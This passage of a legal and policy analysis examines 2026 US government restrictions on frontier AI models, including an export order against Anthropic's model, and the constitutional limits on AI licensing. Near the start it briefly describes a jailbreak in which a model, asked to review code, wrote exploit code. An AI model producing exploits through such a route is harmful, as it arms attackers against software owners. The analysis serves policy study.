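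Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the report came from researchers at Amazon. It said that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreign spies could still get most of what the order denied them by using a Chinese company's model.

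Anthropic ran those tests on its own product while it was losing sales, so the results need outside confirmation. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic also did not say whether officials had first asked it to withdraw the model, which is the most damaging part of Sacks's account.

An unnamed official gave Axios a third explanation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports the official as saying that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Fixing one jailbreak would not have addressed that concern, which is about what the model can do. Officials may have disagreed about what they wanted from Anthropic.

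The Pentagon also had a grudge against Anthropic. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The two sides were in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

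But Hegseth did not issue the order, and the later decisions fit a concern about hacking better than a plan to ruin the company. Lutnick first let vetted organisations use the more dangerous model while keeping the public one offline. He lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurements, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The most likely explanation is probably that officials had a real security concern and judged it more harshly because they distrusted the company, though that is an inference from timing.

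Documents could settle much of this. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of risk, and that such assessments belonged to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had found in writing before 12 June that the jailbreak gave users something no rival model offered, that would strongly support Sacks. If it had written nothing by then, or had found that rival models could do the same, the order would look like panic or a pretext.

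The four House members asked for this evidence by 26 June: the technical evaluations behind the order, the results of testing other models against the same standard, and the dates on which officials first raised their concern and asked for a voluntary fix. Those dates would show whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act. Kessler testified three weeks after the deadline but did not settle most of these points, and he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House.

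### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody could read

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but officials asked for a limited launch instead. Altman, its chief executive, announced the limited launch as "bad news", and the company told officials which partners would get the model. According to the Center for American Progress, which campaigns against the arrangement, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

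The delay lasted at least twelve days. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process, but the arrangement was still de facto licensing. The request to OpenAI also weakens the theory that officials cared only about punishing Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request.

Kessler explicitly connected the two cases in July. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

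The sixty days set by that executive order ended on 1 August. The administration reportedly finished the framework early that month and declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained. The hacking test should stay secret, because developers could train their models to pass it and attackers could learn from it. But that doesn't justify withholding the deadlines or the way officials choose trusted partners. Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two equally capable models alike. The Cato Institute counts such equal treatment among the basic requirements of the rule of law.

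### Whether this was reuse

If officials wanted to punish Anthropic, they plainly used export law for a purpose Congress never intended. Misuse is less clear on Sacks's account, because Congress passed the statute to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, and a tool for finding and exploiting software flaws could well qualify. In his telling, American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

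But Sacks also says that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it. They evidently wanted an unfixed Fable 5 off the American market too, and they turned to export law when the company refused. Transformer argues that they knew a ban on foreigners would force a complete shutdown. A safety recall of a domestic product isn't an export control, though it may be sensible. So even on the account most favourable to officials, they probably reused the export power, though in good faith.

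Kessler's remark is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's motive in June. He described export controls as the way to make American companies submit to a domestic review that the president had just said he did not intend to make compulsory.

There is little sign that officials extracted rents. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models, staff to work with government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for the testers' research. Computing time is worth money, and the company made these promises just after officials had shut down its best products. But the promises all concern safety, some continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government, and nobody has shown that officials obtained an unrelated favour.

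### The Accord, the Force and the prosecutors

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do. Signing was voluntary, and the Accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. An executive order issued the same day only told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents.

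A company that advertises its compliance with the Accord and then ignores it might still be sued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices. That power comes from a much older statute, and the Accord adds only a promise that a company could be sued for breaking.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The Force coordinates policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's proper role, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It cannot license a model or order a halt, because a president cannot give a committee powers that Congress has not granted.

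Several of the Force's members hold such powers in their own jobs, though. The FTC can sue a developer, and the Pentagon can stop buying from one. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Hegseth is also a member. Under its charter, the Force considers whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. Work on the second question could lead to more orders like the one in June without any new law.

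The Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November, is closer to coercive power. Its job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to serve as the department's main contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that, under the founding memorandum, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle. Large departments often coordinate cases this way, but the arrangement also means that the attorney general's deputies can learn of a case against a developer before the developer does, and could press prosecutors to drop or pursue it.

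The Force had not delivered its report as of December. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress by then, and Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, thinks they are very likely to begin investigations in January. Their committees could subpoena CAISI's tests and the messages that officials exchanged before 12 June. The administration would probably resist on national security grounds, but Congress can also subpoena Amazon, which has its own copy of the report that started the affair.

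## How far Congress can delegate the power and shield the licensor

No judge ruled on the June order against Anthropic, but the Supreme Court decided two cases in 2026 that bear directly on a licensing law. The first, in February, made it harder for presidents to claim large new powers under old statutes. The second, in June, made it much easier for them to control the officials who hold powers that a statute clearly grants. Older rules govern how much power Congress may delegate to officials and how closely judges review what those officials do.

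### How vague a standard may be

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and Congress may not delegate it. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), an importer of barium dioxide argued that a tariff law broke this rule by letting the president adjust duties to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge had used the law to raise the duty on the chemical from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test judges still use.

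The test is easy to pass. In 1935 the Court struck down two grants of power to the president, one of which let him approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries. It has not struck down a grant to a government body on this ground since. It has upheld grants of power to license broadcasters in the "public interest" and to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health".

The test nearly changed in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the attorney general decide how a new registration law would apply to about half a million people whose sex offences predated it. Four justices upheld the law after reading it to require registration as soon as feasible. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's approach if a majority wanted to. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two others, argued that Congress must make the policy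 choices itself but may let officials fill in details or find facts.

That majority did not form in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, among others. The law requires the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount but sets no numerical cap. The Court upheld the law 6–3, reading "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Justice Elena Kagan added that requiring a numerical cap would achieve little, since Congress could set one so high that it limited nothing.

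Suppose Congress is choosing between two clauses for an AI licensing law:

- The agency may refuse a licence to any model that poses an unacceptable risk.
- The agency shall refuse a licence if it finds at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths within a year.

Both would probably survive. "Unacceptable risk" is no vaguer than "public interest", and a court could narrow it by reading the rest of the statute, such as a preamble about biological weapons. Under Gorsuch's stricter test, the first clause would probably fail because it leaves Congress's main policy choice to the agency. The second would be much more likely to survive, since Congress has chosen the level of risk and the agency only has to find a fact.

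The number limits officials' discretion less than it seems to, though, because they would still have to estimate the risk. Nobody has data on how often AI models cause mass deaths, so one honest official might put the chance for Larkfield's model at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 5,000. The first would have to refuse the licence, while the second could not refuse it under this clause. A threshold that testers can measure, such as a novice's success rate at a listed laboratory task, would leave officials less discretion but cover fewer dangers.

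Slow rulemaking gives Congress a practical reason to prefer the vaguer clause. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that approval regulation could survive in court but warns that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Scher also helped draft the treaty to halt superintelligence, so he has more reason to worry about a weak regulator than an overbearing one, but the warning is fair. If changing a precise threshold takes two years of rulemaking, Congress will be tempted to write a loose standard that never needs changing, and the intelligible-principle test does not prevent that.

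Congress has less freedom to give power to companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set maximum working hours for their smaller competitors. A law that let the largest AI developers write binding safety tests for Larkfield would probably fail for the same reason. But in *Consumers' Research*, a private company did the fund's calculations, and the majority accepted this because the FCC made the final decision. Outside evaluators like those Anthropic proposes could therefore assess models if an official or a judge decides what to do with the results.

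### Large new powers in old statutes

Under the major questions doctrine, an official who claims an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). A 1970s air-pollution law required the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The agency read this as authority to push the country from coal towards other sources of electricity. The words could be read that way, but the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress would not have made so large a decision in such vague language.

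The Court used similar reasoning to reject other claims that an old law granted a large power. It refused to read a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as authority to mandate vaccines for 84 million people, or a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules as authority to cancel $430 billion of debt. In each case officials tried to reuse an existing power for a new purpose, though they may have acted in good faith.

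The U.S. Supreme Court's tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), tested the doctrine against a president's emergency powers. It concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. President Trump relied on those two words, which are 16 words apart in the statute, to tax goods from nearly every country. He changed the rates at will, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% after he raised one of the tariffs twice in two days.

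On 20 February 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the nine things the Act lists a president may do include blocking and prohibiting imports, but not taxing them. No president had used the Act for tariffs in the half-century since Congress passed it.

The first of these tariffs, on Chinese goods, took effect on 4 February 2025, 381 days before the ruling. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but they stayed in force during the appeals. By the end the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

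Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan and two colleagues thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous", but that may be too pessimistic. The three dissenters had all applied the doctrine in earlier cases, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in his dissent to using it in foreign affairs. If an agency claimed a purely domestic power to license AI under an old safety law, six justices might well still require clear authority.

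### What the doctrine would do to AI controls

The major questions doctrine limits an agency's reuse of old statutes much more than its use of a new one. If Congress says that nobody may release a frontier model without a licence, the agency has clear authority and a developer cannot object under the doctrine. Mark and Scher therefore expect that a licensing system would need new legislation.

The doctrine has force against an attempt to build a licensing regime from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate materials and facilities to promote the national defence. The Institute for Law & AI describes how an administration could in theory use this power to allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet licensing requirements. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the Covid pandemic officials used the Act mainly to speed up production,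 not to restrict it. A court would probably see an unprecedented claim of power over a whole industry, based on general words, as in the tariff case.

The June order against Anthropic is harder to classify. Its unprecedented reach counts against it, but it relied on a statute about exports and national security and affected one company's products. A ninety-day delay could cost Larkfield $1.8 billion, a small fraction of the $430 billion in the student-debt case. An official who acts against one developer at a time may never do anything large enough to count as major, even if the developers together make up the whole industry.

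National security complicates the question further. In the tariff case, Roberts refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine, partly because emergency powers tend to encourage presidents to declare emergencies. He also refused to exempt foreign affairs, but his reason was specific to tariffs, which the Constitution lets only Congress impose in peacetime. He acknowledged that presidents have some foreign-affairs powers of their own and left other uses of the emergency Act undecided. The Act still lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Trump or a successor could try to use it against a model with foreign customers, although the Act's exemption for informational materials might prevent that.

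The votes are also hard to predict. Gorsuch observed that Kagan's group had read broad language generously in the vaccine, eviction and student-debt cases, then read equally broad language narrowly when the president wanted tariffs. Those justices might read a statute generously again if a safety agency with expertise blocked a model it had tested. The coalition that struck down the tariffs could therefore split over AI.

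After Congress passes a licensing law, the doctrine might still restrain a later official who reads it too broadly. Suppose the law mentions weapons and cyberattacks, and a new administration refuses Larkfield a licence because the company's model gives unwelcome answers about immigration. Larkfield could argue that Congress never clearly gave the agency power over political answers. That argument would be strong if the law listed the permitted grounds for refusal, but weaker if the only ground were "unacceptable risk", because the official could call mass persuasion such a risk.

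### Who decides what the words mean

For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. This rule, known as *Chevron* deference, gave each new administration some freedom to change what a law meant. The Supreme Court abolished it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats, although the statute did not say who should pay. The Court held that under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most challenges to agency decisions, judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

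*Loper Bright* helps a developer most when the dispute is over a definition. Larkfield's planned run was below the compute threshold in the hypothetical licensing law, so the law would cover it only if the model had "comparable capability". If the law used only those two words, a judge would decide their meaning, and an agency could not adopt one meaning for Larkfield and another for its rival. But the law covered any model that "the agency judges" to be of comparable capability, and the Court said in *Loper Bright* that Congress may give an agency discretion in this way. A judge would then check only that the agency stayed within the grant and gave sensible reasons. Congress can therefore restore most of the discretion that the ruling took away by adding a few words to a law.

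The ruling also preserved judges' deference to agencies' technical findings. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court upheld a nuclear regulator's prediction that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no significant radiation. It said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. Predictions about an untested AI model would usually qualify. If the agency puts the chance of mass deaths at 1 in 500 and explains its method, a judge is unlikely to substitute an estimate of 1 in 5,000.

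Judges defer even more on national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held that a civil-service board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, although the challengers cited Trump's public statements about Muslims as evidence of his real motive. The tariff ruling is consistent with these cases because the justices decided what the Act's words meant, which is a judge's job, and not whether fentanyl or trade deficits were really emergencies. An official who invokes security against an AI model would get the most deference on whether the threat is real, which is also where a pretext is easiest to hide.

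*Loper Bright* may not apply fully to export controls. It rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Commerce Department's work under the Export Control Reform Act is mostly exempted from that law by the Reform Act itself. A customer like Legion Legaltech can still argue that officials went entirely beyond their powers, but the Court has made that argument very hard to win, and in a 2025 nuclear waste case Kavanaugh compared it to a Hail Mary pass.

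### The licensor and the president

Congress has often tried to keep regulators at some distance from the president by letting him dismiss them only for good cause. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that presidents could dismiss executive officers at will. It made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the causes that the statute required. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt on the theory that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

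Congress built many agencies on that exception. The Court began to narrow it, and in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) it held that Congress could not protect a director who ran an agency alone. That still left room for commissions with several members, such as the panel that ControlAI wants to issue AI licences.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most of Congress's remaining power to protect a licensor's members from dismissal by the president. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts explained that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against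 companies and sues them. An AI licensor that wrote test standards, ruled on applications and suspended models would be doing much the same work, so a president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

Roberts left some questions open:

- The Federal Reserve may be different, because it follows a tradition that began with the first national banks.
- Specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, may also be different.
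- Congress may still shield bodies that only investigate and report.

The Federal Reserve's exception is unlikely to help an AI commission, which would have no comparable history. On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, as Ballotpedia reports. The decision rested on the narrow ground that the administration had not let Cook argue her case, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026).

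Congress could probably still create an independent laboratory to test AI models and publish the results. It is less clear whether Congress could make the laboratory's approval a legal condition of release, because a court might treat the power to block a product as executive power. Anthropic's framework would avoid this difficulty by leaving the final decision to a federal court. The president could not dismiss the judge, though he could still control which developers the agency sued.

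If Congress ignored the ruling and protected AI commissioners from removal anyway, the result would probably be worse than offering no protection. In earlier removal cases, the Court struck out the protection and left the agency's powers in place, much as it did with the attorney general's power in *Chadha*. The president would then control a commission that Congress had made powerful because it expected the commission to be independent. Roberts did not rule out striking down a whole agency if a challenger could show that Congress would not have created it without the protection.

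Other safeguards lose much of their effect. Congress can still require a commission to have members from both parties, but a president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the FTC, designed for five members, was down to two, both Republicans. Empty seats can also prevent a commission from acting. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member, leaving it without a quorum. If an AI commission needed a quorum to issue licences, a president could halt all licensing of new models by dismissing enough commissioners.

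The licensor's staff may not be much safer. Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that the administration had removed the ordinary protections against dismissal from tens of thousands more government positions. A tester who refused to change a result might hold one of those positions.

### Control by the president or protection from him

Roberts defended presidential control as democratic accountability, because voters can dismiss the president who is responsible for a commissioner but not the commissioner. He also argued that a protected agency remains subject to politics because it comes to depend more on Congress. McChesney's used-car example fits this argument, since the FTC was independent of the president when members of Congress collected money from dealers who wanted to stop its rule.

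Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose members were protected from dismissal, pursued a small Oklahoma company called Leachco for four years. An administrative judge sided with Leachco after a full trial. The commission eventually dropped the case, but it first cancelled the judge's ruling so that other companies could not use it. The foundation campaigned for the result in *Slaughter*, and one case cannot show how independent agencies usually behave. But the case does show that a regulator can mistreat a company without any order from the White House.

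Humphrey's own career also suggests that independence doesn't ensure impartiality. According to Gorsuch, he was a failed Senate candidate with close ties to timber companies that had suffered from an FTC investigation, and his party loyalty helped him get the job. Protection from dismissal covered people like him as fully as it covered impartial experts. A president who can dismiss regulators at will can remove one whom industry has captured.

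The argument for independence is that a president can also use the removal power to capture the regulator. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1935 that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Justice Sotomayor argued that protected terms stopped presidents from using agencies to punish enemies or reward friends. The threat of removal works even if no one is fired, because a commissioner who wants to keep her job will avoid decisions that might anger the White House.

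Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared part of this concern. He wrote that a business that annoys the party in power might survive an investigation by one agency, but could then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution based on the rules of a third, all under the same president. Larkfield would be in that position if the licensor, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission all acted against it in the same month. Gorsuch wants the Court to enforce the limits on delegation much more strictly, so that presidents inherit less power through these agencies, but he has not yet persuaded a majority.

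The argument for independence seems stronger for an AI licence. Voters would blame the president for a disaster but would hardly notice a delay to one company's model, so accountability to voters guards fairly well against an overly lax licensor but poorly against a vindictive one. After *Slaughter*, however, Congress can no longer make a licensing body independent, so it has to guard against vindictiveness by some means other than the commissioners' job security.

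### Which routes to capture remain open

The limits on private delegation would stop the largest developers from formally writing the rules for their competitors, but not from lending testers to the agency or suggesting tests that suit their own models. The Defense Production Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The largest developers could use one to agree on safety standards or on how fast to scale up training. Such an agreement might reduce a real danger, but it could also let them slow down together while a newcomer struggled to get the same terms from its customers and suppliers.

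The removal ruling lets a president break that kind of influence, but also lets him replace it with his own. An official can hold up Larkfield's application because its founder supported the president's opponent, and justify the delay by citing the ordinary safety standard and a cautious estimate of the risk. Because this doesn't require an unusual reading of the law, Larkfield has little to challenge under *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine, and the president can dismiss any commissioner who objects.

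Courts offer the most protection against reuse, at least when officials claim a large domestic power under a law that never mentions it. They offer less against a narrow order under a security statute, and the tariff case shows how long even a successful challenge can take. Rent extraction is even harder for courts to stop, because the official may never issue an order. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 gave a court no statute to interpret and no decision to set aside.

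## Free speech, due process and the courts

A developer that cannot show that officials misread a statute may still show that they violated its constitutional rights. For example, the First Amendment forbids the licensor from refusing Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, a licence because its founder criticised the president, even if the statute would allow the refusal under a valid safety standard. Larkfield would still have to prove the motive, and it would need a judge to act before its model is out of date.

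### When the state licenses expression

A prior restraint is a rule or order that forbids expression before it takes place, and American courts presume it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

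In 1979, the government won a court order barring *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The ban lasted about six months, until a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case.

Licences for films or demonstrations are also prior restraints, but courts allow them under certain conditions. Maryland convicted Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, of showing a film without submitting it to the state's censors, although the state admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that a censor must prove that a film is unprotected, and must either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed period. The court must then decide promptly. In the only reported appeal under Maryland's system, the first ruling by a judge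 had taken four months and the final one six.

*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned an Ohio city that let its mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on public property, on whatever terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit, and the Court ruled for it by four votes to three. Justice William Brennan wrote that such a power is dangerous even if the mayor never misuses it, because a newspaper that needs his permission every year may soften its coverage of him. If he does refuse a permit because of an editorial, the newspaper will struggle to prove it, because there is no standard to check his decision against. Opponents of AI licensing make much the same argument.

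The Court was less strict in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for park events of more than fifty people, and the challengers wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana. The ordinance was content-neutral because none of its thirteen grounds for refusal concerned an event's message. It gave officials 14 days to decide, or 28 if they gave notice of an extension. The Court unanimously upheld it, holding that a city can refuse a content-neutral permit without going to court, but that its standards must be definite enough for a judge to review.

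The licensing law in the Larkfield example would be hard to defend if these rules applied to it. Its ninety-day deadline is paused whenever the agency asks a question, and "unreasonable risk" gives a judge little to review. Larkfield could sue before applying, as the *Plain Dealer* did, and would not have to prove that any official had behaved badly.

### Whether a model is speech

The rules apply only if a licence restricts expression. Brennan said that the rule against unlimited discretion does not normally cover licences such as building permits, because officials can rarely use them to censor anyone. It is unsettled whether an AI model is more like a newspaper or a building.

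The closest precedents come from an earlier dispute over export controls. In the 1990s a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and needed a government licence to publish it online. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that Snuffle's source code, the version programmers read and write, was expression and that the licensing rules failed the *Freedman* test. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, but said judges should also consider what the code does when it runs.

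Neither case settles much. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they could decide it. Later courts have usually accepted that code is partly expression but have upheld restrictions on what it does, such as unlocking DVDs.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media companies remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company expresses itself when it selects posts under its own content standards. AI developers can argue that they do something similar when they train a model to refuse some requests and answer others in a certain tone. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a concurrence that a company's free-speech claim may weaken if it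 lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful.

The First Amendment may apply differently to training, weights and outputs. The argument that it protects training relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites whose message she rejected. Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026) argues that Anthropic necessarily expresses values when it trains its Claude models on a written set of principles, and that the government therefore cannot make the company train a model with different values. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* and the free-speech group FIRE (2026) also call the company's design choices protected expression.

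This argument works better against a licensor that demands particular opinions than against one that wants a model to stop writing code for cyberattacks. Engineers put values into cars and medicines too, and regulators still inspect those.

Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection. Mark and Scher point out that people do not discuss ideas by exchanging trillions of numbers that instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in Bernstein's case. Their comparison is reasonable, but it has less legal support than they suggest, because the judges expressed no opinion on object code.

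A model's outputs have the strongest claim to First Amendment protection, mainly because of the rights of the people who read them. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although its foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. Mark and Scher conclude that courts will probably protect a model's text as the speech of the person using it, without giving the model itself rights. The objection to protecting outputs is that nobody intends a chatbot's exact words. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

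A licence that depended on how a model answers questions about immigration would probably violate users' free-speech rights, even if the model's weights had no such protection. That would answer part of the case against creating a licensing power. But if officials refused a licence because of a model's politics and cited hacking risks instead, the refusal would be much harder to challenge on these grounds, because the stated reason has nothing to do with opinions.

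### Testing the case that licensing is constitutional

Mark and Scher think a licensing requirement for AI models could survive a First Amendment challenge even if courts treat AI as speech. They would include protections based on *Freedman*: clear standards, fast decisions, judicial review and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The level of scrutiny would then depend on whether the law's safety tests are content-neutral. If they are, the law need only be substantially related to an important government interest, and courts have accepted even saving energy as one. If the tests depend on content, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which few laws are.

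They hope that courts will treat safety tests as limits on conduct, such as scheming or helping to build weapons, but concede that some tests will depend on content. Enforcing a rule against biological weapons instructions requires someone to read what the model writes. The Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law that regulates speech by subject faces strict scrutiny even if its purpose is innocent.

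Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to argue that licensing could pass the strict test. In that case, the Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher infer that the government could also block a model over a future danger. But the Court stressed that Americans acting independently of those groups could still say what they liked about them. A developer that publishes a model for everyone is not working with terrorists, though some terrorists may download it.

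A later case offers more support for licensing. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it shut down in the United States. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but they used intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to meet than strict scrutiny, because the government's concern was China's access to users' data. A licensor that blocked a model over its hacking ability could similarly argue that its decision did not depend on what people say with the model.

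Mark and Scher also suggest modelling the tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety frameworks, which would help show that the law is narrow. It would also let two of the largest licensees shape the standard for everyone else, and a court hearing a First Amendment challenge would have no particular reason to object.

Their conclusion seems right for a fast licence limited to a few listed dangers. It is doubtful for ControlAI's proposal, which would let the regulator define "unacceptable levels of risk", and for any agency that takes months to test a model. Under *Freedman*, slow administrative procedure is a constitutional defect as well as a practical one, but the Court has not said how short the deadline must be for a test that takes longer than reviewing a film.

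### Punishing speech, directly or through others

Larkfield can bring a retaliation claim whether or not its model is speech, because its founder's public statements plainly are. It must show that:

- the statements were constitutionally protected
- the official's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking
- the statements were a substantial reason for that response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway, not just that it could have. A broad safety standard helps a vindictive official by making the refusal lawful on its face and by making it easier to claim that an impartial official would have refused too.

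Officials may not use private companies to punish speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had privately offered to go easy on an insurer's violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Rent extraction works the same way, by trading leniency for an unrelated favour, so *Vullo* set one of the few rules that directly forbid a version of it. But the rule applies only when the favour involves suppressing speech, so it would not stop an official from demanding that a company build a data centre in a certain state.

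The remedy is also weak. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that the regulator did not have to pay damages, because the law had not clearly prohibited her conduct when she acted. An official who tries a new kind of pressure may have the same defence.

### Hearings and reasons

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. Judges weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake without a hearing, and the government's reasons for haste. In a real emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing later.

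A company's existing licence is normally property that the state cannot take without a hearing. A first-time applicant often has no such property, because hoping for a benefit does not create a right to it. The wording of the statute can change this. If the statute requires the agency to issue a licence once an applicant meets listed conditions, the applicant may have a legal entitlement before it receives anything, but it probably has none if the statute only allows the agency to issue one. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to specify when a developer's entitlement begins.

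Judges can also set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. This review can expose a pretext, as it did in 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the documents in the case. But a judge who finds a decision arbitrary normally sends it back to the agency, which can try again with a better explanation.

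### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

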